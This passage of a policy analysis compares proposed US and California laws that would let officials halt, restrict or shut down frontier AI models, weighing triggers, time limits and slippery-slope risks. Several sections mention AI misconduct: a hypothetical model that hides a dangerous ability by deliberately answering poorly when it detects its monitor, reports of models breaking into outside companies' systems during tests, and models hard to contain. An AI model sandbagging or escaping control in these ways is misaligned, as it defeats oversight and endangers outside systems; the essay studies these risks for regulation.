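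The act also relies on private verifiers. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an independent organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. According to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the verifier judges whether, given the developer's precautions, a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. It must refer an imminent danger to the Secretary within 72 hours. A private firm that the developer pays would therefore do much of the weighing. The firm would have reason to be strict, since the department would revoke its licence if it failed to spot unsafe models, but it would also have reason to be lenient to avoid losing a client.

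A more basic problem is that the act covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and officials may raise this threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, the act would not cover those models until Congress amended it.

### What the developers propose

Under the framework OpenAI published on 2 June, the Commerce Department's testing centre would evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend precautions. The developer would decide whether to follow them, but would have to publish the findings and its response, and could later be liable for severe harm. The centre could not block a release whatever it found, which is in effect a fixed limit on state power.

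The limit does the most harm when the centre finds something terrible. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on the framework, Khan (2026) pointed out that paying damages after a catastrophe does not undo it. She also criticised the rule that lets a developer go ahead if the centre misses its deadline, because the regime would then be weakest when the centre had the most work. She suggested a limited extension instead, which seems clearly better. An extra two weeks would be a small burden on the developer, and the government still could not delay it past a fixed date. Khan accepted that it is valuable not to have a single government censor between a company and its users.

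Anthropic published its proposals eight days after OpenAI. Khan describes Amodei's accompanying essay as a call for testing modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, with a government that can block or reverse a release if a model fails. In the more detailed Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) would let an agency act in four situations:

- the developer has not completed or published the required reports;
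- the outside evaluator was unqualified or not independent;
- the evaluator did not get enough time or access;
- the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the model's safeguards.

The agency could seek fines or stop the developer from releasing further models until it corrected the problem. In extreme cases it could restrict a model already in use.

Anthropic offers lawmakers a choice of safeguards. The law could require the agency to sue and let a court impose the remedy, with emergency measures that expire unless the court upholds them. It could require the agency to hold equally capable models to the same standard. Or it could forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of risk, allowing it to intervene only in the four situations.

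This last safeguard would protect developers well against an official with a grudge, but it could be dangerous. The government has intelligence about weapons programmes and cyberattacks that no private evaluator can see. If secret evidence showed that a model was helping a hostile state build a biological weapon, and the evaluator had missed it, the agency couldn't act until it found some fault in the paperwork. Requiring officials to take their own evidence to a judge would guard against the same abuse with less danger.

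In October Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft bill. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), which credits Politico with the story, reports that only a judge of the federal district court in Washington could suspend a model, at the Commerce Department's request. A suspension would require an imminent threat that exceeds the thresholds in the table and arises from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. The draft bars every other department and official from suspending a model's development, release or internal use. Unlike the clause in the FRONTIER Act, this bar does not appear to depend on the officials' reasons for acting, so it would be harder to evade.

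The draft is narrower than the June framework, which referred to a "significant" risk and did not require it to be imminent. The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting. In June, Anthropic opposed overriding state law unless the federal law was at least as strong as its framework. A spokesperson said the draft is in line with the framework, but its test for when the government may block a model seems to fall short of Anthropic's condition.

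Companies that draft such rules have a stake in them because the rules will bind them. Anthropic lost two models to an order that its draft would forbid. OpenAI proposed an evaluator that cannot block models, and shortly afterwards delayed a model at the government's request. Large developers may also gain from tests that smaller rivals cannot afford. Khan warned that the required evaluations could work as a tollbooth for start-ups trying to reach the frontier.

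Anthropic's self-interest is a better reason to check its definitions than to reject its safeguards. Requiring a judge's approval protects every developer, including Anthropic's competitors, and Anthropic was asking for a stronger blocking power than any bill then before Congress contained. But its framework would make developers report a loss of control only if it caused death or injury. Since April, Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside companies during tests, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026). Nobody was hurt, so under the framework Anthropic would probably not have had to report those incidents as a loss of control. The FRONTIER Act has no such injury requirement.

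### California's plan

On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations for a state law that would go further than either House bill in some respects. According to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set minimum standards for all AI developers and require independent tests throughout training, development and release. It could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors without human input.

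These are proposals for legislators to take up. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) calls them "next steps". Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor would probably have to sign any resulting bill. The legislature's most important task is to define an emergency. An article in the Lost Coast Outpost (2026), *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases*, describes a power to shut down systems that state officials "deem dangerous". A statute with that wording would let the officials who issue a shutdown order also decide what justifies it.

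Congress could block much of this plan. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, submit to outside evaluation or report incidents. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) defends this as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. The Act would clearly block California's required tests. It might not block the state's shutdown power, because emergency orders are not on its list of subjects closed to the states, and the clause that makes the federal procedure exclusive binds only federal officials.

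California could end up in the odd position of keeping the power to shut models down but losing the power to make developers test them, which would leave it with less evidence for deciding when to order a shutdown. A developer might also satisfy the Commerce Department and still face a shutdown order from California. Because several leading developers are based in the state, such an order could affect users everywhere.

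### A model that hides an ability

Suppose a developer discovers that a model it released three months ago can write working attacks on the control systems of power stations. The model has hidden this ability from its monitoring software by deliberately giving poor answers whenever it detects the monitor. Nobody has used the ability, and nobody has been harmed.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, it is a covered incident if a system conceals a capability from a monitoring mechanism. The Secretary could order a shutdown the same day if that seemed proportionate. But developers are most likely to discover such behaviour through testing, and the bill excludes behaviour in structured tests. So the Secretary would need evidence that the system had also concealed the capability during ordinary use.

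Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary's powers would depend on what the model was hiding. The Secretary could issue a provisional order over a hidden ability to attack power stations, because such attacks could plausibly kill more than 50 people. Nobody has exploited the ability, so there would be time to give the developer notice and let it propose a fix. The order could cover only requests about industrial control systems. If the model had been hiding skill at chess, the Secretary could not issue an order at all. The developer would have to report the deception only if it showed a material increase in catastrophic risk.

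Anthropic's draft would probably leave the model online, because the Commerce Department would have to convince a judge that the model posed an imminent threat. That is hard to argue about an ability that nobody has used and nobody outside the company knows about.

The Kill Switch Act's trigger has some merit here, because a model that successfully hid one ability may be hiding others. The developer's earlier safety tests are then no longer reliable, and officials cannot tell how large the risk is. Waiting for proof of catastrophic danger makes little sense when the model has been interfering with the evidence. These concerns justify an investigation and perhaps a short restriction on the model, but not an order with no end date.

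A law could reflect this by setting a separate trigger for each step. Concealment alone might justify an inspection and a ten-day restriction, while a longer suspension would require a finding of catastrophic risk. Each of the two House bills instead has one trigger for all its orders, from a minor restriction to a complete halt.

### Is a built-in switch a weakness?

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) criticise lawmakers for leaving it dangerously unclear who should operate a kill switch, what it should turn off and when its use is justified. The proposals do say who should decide, but they differ on the choice: the Secretary of Homeland Security, the Secretary of Commerce, a judge, or officials of one state. Homeland Security has the agency that defends critical infrastructure, and Commerce has the centre that tests frontier models. A judge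 knows less about AI than either department but has no stake in the outcome.

Thousands of products can depend on one model, so it is hard to decide what a kill switch should turn off. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a commercial product from the software company MuleSoft that can stop a single request, a session, an agent or a customer's whole account. It works by blocking the credentials an agent needs to get into other systems. A switch like this can stop one misbehaving agent without cutting off a hospital that uses the same model. Lieu's bill would allow such narrow orders. It would also require the Secretary to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing the rules on what companies must build, but not when deciding whether to shut a model down.

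Some critics oppose any mandatory kill switch. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) dismisses the idea as policy inspired by science fiction. CyberScoop argues that a switch is a deliberate vulnerability that attackers will try to exploit. As banks, power grids and water systems come to rely on AI agents, anyone who got control of the switch could disable them all at once. Foreign governments might also avoid American models that Washington can turn off.

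The article's main example is the Clipper Chip, a device that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt phone calls while still letting the police listen. The example is weaker than the article suggests, because the flaw that the researcher Matt Blaze published in 1994 let users evade government access but did not let strangers listen to their calls. The example is better evidence that a mandatory control can fail than that an attacker can hijack one.

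The security argument is not very strong for models that run on a developer's own servers. The developer can already turn them off, as Anthropic did within hours in June, and the bill would leave it in charge of the switch. An attacker who stole the right administrator's password could cause the same outage today.

The argument is much stronger for copies that run on a customer's systems. Anthropic, for example, cannot access Claude once the Defense Department has deployed it. If CISA's rules required companies to be able to stop every copy, Anthropic might have to add a remote connection to some of the country's most sensitive networks. That would give attackers a new way in and give the company the power over military systems that the department said it feared. The bill leaves open whether the rules would cover such copies.

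The bill's supporters made their case the day Lieu and Moran introduced it, before critics had raised the security argument. Mark Beall, the president of the AI Policy Network, said that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", meaning that customers will trust AI with more important work if they know someone can stop it. Other supporters stressed that no law currently guarantees that developers can shut down their systems. Lieu's office also cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring this ability. These points support the first part of the bill better than the second, because a company can be able to shut down its systems without giving the government the right to do so.

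Lieu argued that the government needs clear authority and a clear process. This partly addresses the worry about foreign customers, who have already lost access to American models once, under an export letter that gave no reasons. A statute with published triggers might alarm them less, if the triggers were narrow enough to be predictable.

CyberScoop argues instead for mandatory red-teaming, stronger security requirements and clear liability. Those measures would make accidents less likely but would not stop a system already causing harm. CISA would have to issue binding rules within 90 days but would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting a system down safely, so companies might have to build the switch before receiving advice on how to protect it. Congress could address part of the security objection by changing this timetable.

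## Should the limits differ for training, internal use and release?

A kill switch can stop only the copies of a model that its developer controls. Before training, there is no model to stop, and once the developer publishes the weights, it no longer controls most copies. Officials also know much more about a model at some stages than at others, so a limit that works well for a hosted model may be too loose for one whose weights are about to be published.

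Suppose a company plans to spend $1 billion training a model that will unexpectedly turn out to be very good at attacking power stations. The state could intervene at four points.

| | Before training | Training and internal use | Hosted release | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What officials can observe** | Chips, power supply, the company's plans | Test results and logs, if the company shares them or inspectors get in | Accidents, complaints, outsiders' tests | Outsiders' tests, but little of what people do with their copies |
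| **Who bears the burden of an order** | The company and its investors | The company and its researchers | Customers and users as well | Anyone who obeys it |
| **Can the harm be reversed?** | None has happened yet | Not if agents attack outsiders or thieves take the weights | Past harm often cannot, but most new harm stops | No, and new harm continues |
| **Can the order be reversed?** | Yes, at the cost of lost time | Yes, from saved weights | Yes, though some customers may have left | A delay can, while a late ban achieves little |

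### Before training

Before training, officials can count the chips and read the company's plans, but they have no model to test. The plans would not mention attacks on power stations, because nobody intended this model to carry them out. To prevent the danger reliably, officials would have had to block every training run of that size.

Mistaken bans at this point are also hard to notice. A hospital that would have used the model to find flaws in its systems doesn't know what it has lost, so it won't complain. Almost all the objections will come from the company, and officials can easily dismiss them as self-interest.

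A limit on the size of training runs has the advantage that outsiders can check it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict both the scale of training and dangerous AI research, while preserving access to today's safe applications. Verification is central to the plan because the parties do not trust each other. Inspectors could verify the limit on training much more easily than the limit on research, because a large run needs many chips, while a few people can develop a dangerous idea with very little equipment.

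In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, proposed a model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, intended to give officials better evidence. *RTFB*, by the blogger thezvi, goes through it clause by clause. A new agency would have sorted models into tiers of concern. Models trained with fewer than 10²⁴ operations would initially have faced no restrictions. Above that, a developer would have had to register its training plan, test the model every month, and stop training if the model scored 80% on any of several listed benchmarks. A model of high concern would have needed separate permits for its hardware, its training, possession of its weights, and its deployment.

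To get the training permit, the developer had to describe the most capable model it intended to build, forecast how the model's abilities would develop, and plan what to do if the results differed, including a full halt. Officials could then compare the forecast with what happened. The power-station ability would have counted as a mismatch, provided someone thought to test for it.

The bill gave the agency a lot of discretion. Officials would have scored each application partly on the applicant's reputation, so a developer could meet every technical requirement and still be refused. thezvi pointed out that this could shut out newcomers or companies that the administration disliked. He also accepted that purely technical rules would have to be stricter for everyone, because they would have to be safe even for developers who look for loopholes. The agency would have had to review its thresholds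 every year and correct any that were inadequate, but it would have had no duty to relax any that were no longer needed.

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". This criticism applies more strongly to the permit for releasing a model than to the permit for hardware, because assembling chips is not publication.

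### Training and internal use

The best argument for regulating AI inside companies is that serious harm has already started there. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the Hugging Face attack began during a safety exercise. A regulator that could act only once a model was sold would have had no power over the internal model that did most of the damage.

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for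 internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

If the law restricts only release, a company whose model fails a safety test can keep running it internally. Outsiders are least able to see what a model does there, so the most dangerous models could receive less scrutiny than the ones that are released.

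Developers have accepted parts of this argument. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quotes commitments by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to halt or pause development in some circumstances, but complains that none of the three has taken meaningful steps to back up its commitment.

Security is also a good reason to keep the state out. Inspectors assessing an internal model may need its weights, the logs of its behaviour and the company's research plans, which are among the company's most valuable secrets. Each additional person with access is someone a spy could bribe or hack. If the weights leaked through an inspection, anybody could run a model that the company had kept internal.

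The evidence of danger is also weakest during training, because the model has no customers and has usually harmed nobody. Testers deliberately provoke bad behaviour, so a frightening result may be weak evidence of how the model would behave in ordinary use. Some safety researchers train models to deceive people in order to learn how to detect deception. A rule that halted every deceptive model would stop this work.

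These objections are much stronger against stopping research than against requiring companies to report on it. A developer can tell the state about escapes, thefts and large-scale internal use without handing over any weights. If the company discovers the power-station ability halfway through training and moves the model to isolated machines, officials have good reason to check the isolation but little reason to stop the training. If the model gets onto the internet anyway, people outside the company are at risk and a halt is much easier to justify.

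A short halt is also fairly easy to reverse, because the company can resume from saved weights. If the $1 billion run takes 100 days, a ten-day halt wastes at most about $100 million of computing time, and less if the company can use the chips for something else.

### Models that never leave the company

Many laws and bills do not clearly cover internal models because they define what they cover by whether it has been released. For example, in Congress.wiki's text of the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), a 2025 Senate bill, a developer "deploys" a model when it gives someone access outside its own custody.

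Suppose the company with the power-station model never sells access to it, but runs thousands of copies to write software to sell and to design the next model. Nobody outside the company has access, so it has not deployed the model, and a rule against deploying it without approval would not apply. The rule would apply as soon as the company gave one customer a login, although the danger would hardly have changed. It is similarly unclear whether the AI Kill Switch Act covers internal use, because it applies to technology offered through a hosted service or something like it.

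S. 2938 would have officials develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalisation, and send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days. But officials would need another law to use most of those options.

California's vetoed S.B. 1047 would have applied earlier, before a developer began to train a covered model. By then, the developer would have needed to be able to shut down the training run, the model and any modified versions it controlled. If a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the developer could still have trained and evaluated it but could not have used it for other purposes, such as running thousands of copies to write software.

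Governor Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering whether anyone used them in risky settings. This is a fair objection to restrictions on use, but a weaker one to the shutdown duty, which would have interrupted nothing until someone needed to stop a model. The duty would also have covered only copies the developer controlled, not those that other people had downloaded.

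### Why a recall works for hosted models

A hosted model's weights stay on the company's servers, so the company can stop all further use by turning the model off, as Anthropic did with Fable in June. But attackers would still know anything they had already learned from it, such as a flaw in a power station's software.

Officials have more evidence at this point than at any earlier one, because outsiders can test the model and victims can report attacks.

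A mistaken order also affects far more people after release. Halting training mainly burdens the developer, while withdrawing a hosted model can interrupt work at hospitals that had no part in the dispute. Time limits and narrower measures therefore matter most at this stage.

### Why control over open weights has to come first

A recall of published weights fails because each copy runs on its owner's machines without contacting the developer. The owner can also pass the copy on or retrain it to remove its safeguards.

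The state could still order websites to delete the files and forbid companies to sell services based on them. But suppose 10,000 people have downloaded the power-station model and 99% obey an order to delete it. The other 100 still have copies, and any of them can post it again. Those who obey will mostly be hospitals, universities and businesses, while a criminal who wants to attack a power station will keep the model. A late ban could therefore deprive defenders of the model without stopping attackers.

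To be effective, a control on model weights has to apply before they are published. Under the Center for AI Policy's bill, officials reviewing a permit for weights would have considered whether the developer knew its customers' identities and gave access only to people with permits. A developer that published its weights could do neither, so the bill would have made open release of a high-concern model very difficult.

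Some of the large benefits of open weights come from the same lack of control. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' records to another company, and officials cannot abruptly cut off its access with a letter. A ban on open weights would remove this protection against political shutdowns.

The state has reason to delay publication for a time, because it can lift a mistaken ban later but can never undo a mistaken permission. Taken alone, this reasoning would justify delaying forever, because officials can always learn a little more by waiting.

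One compromise is to require a period of hosted release first. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the company's tests missed a severe danger, and that each three months of hosted use would reveal a danger that is still hidden 60% of the time. If officials block publication whenever a danger appears, the chance of publishing a dangerous model changes as follows:

| Hosted period before publication | Chance of publishing a dangerous model | Reduction from the extra three months |
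|---|---|---|
| **None** | 5% | – |
| **Three months** | 2% | 3 percentage points |
| **Six months** | 0.8% | 1.2 percentage points |
| **Nine months** | 0.32% | 0.48 percentage points |

The first three months of hosting help much more than months seven to nine. The law could therefore require developers to host a model for a short period before publishing its weights, and allow publication afterwards unless officials show a specific danger. The benefit would probably be smaller than in the table, because some dangerous abilities appear only after people retrain the weights, which customers of a hosted model usually cannot do. The delay would also achieve little if another developer had already published an equally capable model.

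### The Ban Superintelligence Act

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538), a bill that would control a model at all four points. It would permanently ban superintelligence and immediately pause work on "advanced" AI systems, meaning those trained with at least 10²⁵ operations (Stan 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The EU uses almost the same threshold to decide which developers must assess and report serious risks, a much lighter burden than stopping work.

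The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, with no deadline for either. Congress could prolong it for years by refusing to fund the department, or a president could do so by leaving its posts empty, and neither would have to defend the pause.

After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the company would also have to give the department's secretary complete access to its digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial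 Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), adds that the department would monitor frontier systems throughout their lives and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. A company could not avoid these powers by keeping its model internal, which is the bill's main advantage over laws that apply only once a model is released.

According to Wilkins, the secretary would have total authority to define "advanced" AI and could adjust the threshold as the technology changed. S. 2938, however, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and requires Congress to approve any alternative definition, according to Congress Docket. Congress may be slow to update the number, but a secretary who can change it alone could lower it to cover a company he dislikes. Letting the secretary's changes take effect at once but lapse after six months unless Congress votes to keep them would reduce both problems.

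Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison and, according to Wilkins, ten-year bans on working in the industry. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explained as forced dissolution. Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak because people who build a nuclear weapon know what they are building, while developers often discover a model's abilities only after training it. The definition of superintelligence is also vague. In the sponsors' summary, it includes any system that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Stan describes a narrower definition in the bill's text, under which the system must beat humans in most domains. Prosecutors could argue that some models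 already on sale meet the summary's looser definition.

The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which, according to Roll Call, include the capacity to deceive humans. Read literally, the ban could make criminals of researchers who study deception. Long prison terms would be much easier to defend if prosecutors had to prove that a developer knew its model was illegal and the law exempted controlled safety research.

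The bill's supporters include several current employees of AI companies. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). If it could go extremely wrong, waiting for evidence of harm could be disastrous, and a ban on development makes more sense than a recall. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but asked for "a more measured approach".

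Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress. Democrats have since won a majority, and Wilkins said in November that the bill was gaining support, although it was unclear whether moderate Democrats would back it.

### The NSA's request to pause research

The state can also try to stop research without issuing an order. In early December 2026, *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had already told the government about weaknesses they had found, and they say these pose no immediate threat to the public.

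They replied on 5 December in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They announced no pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. Restricting access goes some way towards the small team that the NSA wanted, so the reply was not quite a refusal.

The agency had a serious reason to ask. Once a method for breaking widely used encryption spreads, nobody can recall it, just as nobody can recall published model weights. But the NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it may benefit from keeping a weakness secret. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), but opposed slowing the research. She argued that nobody can assume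 such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, a pause would mainly delay the people trying to replace weak encryption.

An informal request also avoids most of the limits that would apply to an order. It needs no statute or published reasons, it has no end date, and a company that objects has no decision to challenge in court. The companies were legally free to decline, but the NSA's director also decides which models enter the government's voluntary review before release, so a company that expects to need the agency's goodwill may not feel free to refuse.

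Congress could require officials to put any request to stop research in writing, send a copy to a congressional committee, and either withdraw the request or seek a court order within a fixed period, such as 14 days. The NSA could still warn a company about a dangerous discovery within minutes, and the details could stay classified.

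## Do graded powers stay within their steps?

A 14-day deadline on requests to stop research would protect companies only if officials could not renew the request at will. American presidents have usually renewed their emergency powers, often for decades, which supports the fear that a temporary power over AI would become permanent. But many ordinary regulators rarely use their strongest powers, and some have waited too long to use them.

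### Emergencies that outlast their causes

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block transactions, freeze property and restrict trade after declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat. Congress passed it and the National Emergencies Act of 1976 to restrain presidents, after congressional investigators found that the country had been in a state of emergency for more than 40 years.

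The table shows how many emergencies have relied on the 1977 law. The figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2019) and later editions by Casey (2020) and Casey, Rennack and Elsea (2024).

| Date of count | Declared since 1979 | Still in force | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| **August 2019** | 56 | 31 | 25 |
| **July 2020** | 59 | 33 | 26 |
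| **March 2022** | 67 | 37 | 30 |
| **January 2024** | 69 | 39 | 30 |
| **September 2025** | 77 | 46 | 31 |

Between the first count and the last, presidents declared 21 new emergencies and only six ended. The pace has also risen. In *Trump far outpaces predecessors in calling national emergencies*, Yourish and Smart counted nine in President Trump's first seven months back in office.

The president can renew an emergency each year with a short notice. Presidents sometimes miss even this step, without much consequence. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* records that one emergency over Iran technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal came late. Another, from April 1980, appears never to have been renewed or ended.

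Congress originally gave itself the power to end an emergency by a vote that the president could not veto. After a Supreme Court decision made such votes unconstitutional, Congress switched to a resolution that he can veto. If he does, 146 of the House's 435 members can keep the emergency going by voting against an override. By January 2024 Congress had ended only one emergency this way, the one over COVID-19, which did not rely on the 1977 law.

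These counts overstate the ratchet somewhat. Congress has often told presidents to use the law for sanctions, so many of the long emergencies reflect what Congress wanted. Presidents have also ended some emergencies when the reason for them passed, including those over Nicaragua in 1990 and South Africa in 1991.

Presidents have used the law for more and more purposes, which is stronger evidence of a ratchet. At first they targeted foreign governments, and later terrorists, hackers and people connected with the International Criminal Court. In 2025 the president used it to put tariffs on imports from almost every country.

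### Export controls that did not expire

Export controls, which the government used against Anthropic in June 2026, once depended on a statute that Congress had to keep renewing. When the statute lapsed in 1983, President Reagan declared the lapse a national emergency and used the 1977 emergency powers law to keep the controls in force. In *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, Casey (2022) found that presidents had done this six times, for a total of 29 years.

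The longest of these emergencies began in August 2001. Congress passed a permanent export-control statute in 2018, but it left three sections of the old law to operate through emergency powers. The president renewed the 2001 emergency again in August 2025.

Congress could have objected to the arrangement but mostly accepted it, and courts generally treated it as authorised. An expiry date therefore limits officials only if no other law lets them do the same thing. Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act would lapse after 45 or 90 days, but this would do little to limit officials if they could then use export law instead. The clause that stops officials from using other laws may matter more than the time limits.

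### Limits that held in court

In August 2020 Trump used the 1977 law against two Chinese-owned apps, TikTok and WeChat. The Commerce Department then banned business transactions that the apps needed to operate in the United States. Three federal courts blocked the bans within about three months, as Casey and colleagues describe.

In the two TikTok cases, the judges relied on a fixed limit in the statute, which bars the president from restricting "informational materials" such as films and photographs, even indirectly. So they did not have to decide whether the danger of Chinese spying outweighed users' interest in sharing videos. The WeChat judge did weigh the two sides, and found that the ban restricted far more speech than it needed to, since the government could have kept the app off official devices instead.

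The government lost under both methods, but a judge more deferential on national security could easily have decided the WeChat case differently. The exception for informational materials left judges less room to defer. But the exception might not protect an AI model, because another court has upheld a rule that excludes export-controlled software from it.

The TikTok rulings also left open whether the app could stay. Their limit on the president moved that decision to Congress, which passed a law in 2024 requiring TikTok's owner to sell the app or face a ban. The Supreme Court upheld the law.

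The tariffs of 2025 took longer to undo. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the 1977 law does not authorise them (Hickey, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*, 2026). The ruling led Trump to turn at once to a weaker power, a 1974 trade law that caps tariffs at 15% and ends them after 150 days unless Congress votes to extend them (Bloomberg Government, *Tariffs Are Becoming Congress's Problem*, 2026). But importers had by then paid the first of the 2025 tariffs for about a year. A developer that waited a year for such a ruling would probably have replaced the model in question.

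### How a mild rule can lead to a stricter one

*The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003) describes several ways one decision can make a stronger one more likely, even when everyone can tell the two apart. For example, a gun register could lead to confiscation because it shows the police which homes to search and may give them legal grounds to do so.

He shows how this can happen without anyone changing their mind. Suppose a new policy needs 55% support, and the police want cameras on street lamps. Twenty percent of voters oppose cameras, 20% want cameras without face recognition, and 60% want both. But 30% of each of the last two groups think any cameras cost too much. A proposal for cameras with face recognition gets 42% and fails, while cameras alone get 56% and pass. Once the city has paid for the cameras, nobody objects to the cost any more, and face recognition passes with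 60%. By voting for cameras, the people who wanted them without face recognition helped bring about the result they most opposed.

The AI Kill Switch Act could work in a similar way. If Congress passed only the part that makes companies build a means of stopping their systems, a later Congress could more easily add the power to order its use. Reporting duties carry less of this risk than gun registration, because the government already knows who the leading developers are. But an incident report could later be used as evidence for a shutdown order, much as a gun register could support a search warrant. Using reports this way helps when the order is justified, but it also gives companies a reason to report less.

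Volokh's "enforcement need" mechanism relies on people who dislike a rule but dislike seeing others flout it even more. It fits the voluntary review of new models well. If a company declined the review, officials who had never wanted to make it compulsory might start to support doing so. Kessler has already told Congress that his bureau has tools for dealing with such a company.

A moderate rule can also fail because it is too hard to administer. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes* attributes this partly to the effort of making and reviewing complicated decisions. In June, a restriction on foreigners became a shutdown for everyone within hours because Anthropic could not check nationality. An order to block one dangerous ability could also turn into a full shutdown if the agency had too few engineers to test the company's filter.

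Changes in attitude are harder to predict. *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, argues that people infer that an existing rule is probably justified, and then accept other rules with the same justification. A licence might therefore lead the public to see releasing a model as a privilege that the state grants.

Volokh explains how such slopes could work but does not measure how often they do. He notes that confiscation followed gun registration in England, New York City and Australia, but accepts that nobody can be sure registration helped to cause it. State AI legislation has also moved toward weaker controls. New York has cut the RAISE Act's maximum penalties, and later state bills left out the shutdown duty in California's S.B. 1047.

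Volokh's argument also gives supporters of graded powers a reason to accept fixed limits. A legislator who likes incident reporting but fears political shutdowns may vote against both. If the law already rules out political shutdowns, she can vote for reporting with less worry. He adds that the protection could also expand over time, until judges used it to strike down the reporting duty.

### Do regulators climb the pyramid?

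It is unclear whether regulators follow the enforcement pyramid in practice. Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, measured how businesses perceived an agency's reactions to them during investigations. They found little evidence that the agency responded harshly to resistance and leniently to cooperation. Where it did, they found slight evidence that this affected the businesses' behaviour as the theory predicts, but not their attitudes.

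There is better evidence that escalation works when regulators use it. Under the US Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency labels some repeat offenders "high priority violators" and treats them more severely until they resolve their violations. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) uses a statistical model of how plants decide whether to invest in cleaner equipment to estimate the effect of this policy. Without escalation, the same total in fines would leave pollution damage an estimated 164% higher, and keeping damage at its current level would take fines 519% higher. These figures come from a simulation, not an experiment, but they show why saving severe treatment for repeat offenders can help.

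Christian (2017), in *Enhanced enforcement outcomes through a responsive regulation approach to sales tax enforcement*, studied businesses in Florida that had evaded sales tax. Officials talked with them at length and put off harsher penalties for those that cooperated. The approach brought in more revenue, with a reported return of 2.17 to 1.

Compliance depends on how regulators treat people as well as on how severe their sanctions are. In a 1994 study of Australian nursing homes, Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite, who co-wrote the pyramid theory, found that compliance improved most when inspectors expressed disapproval but treated managers with respect. Inspectors who humiliated managers or merely sympathised with them got worse results.

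The lower steps can also work without escalation. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson reported in 2012 that Californian workplaces chosen at random for a safety inspection later had 9.4% fewer injuries than similar workplaces that were not chosen.

Jeroen van der Heijden, a professor of regulatory practice in New Zealand, reviewed the wider research in *Responsive regulation (4)* (2020). He found 24 separate cases in which researchers had directly assessed the approach:

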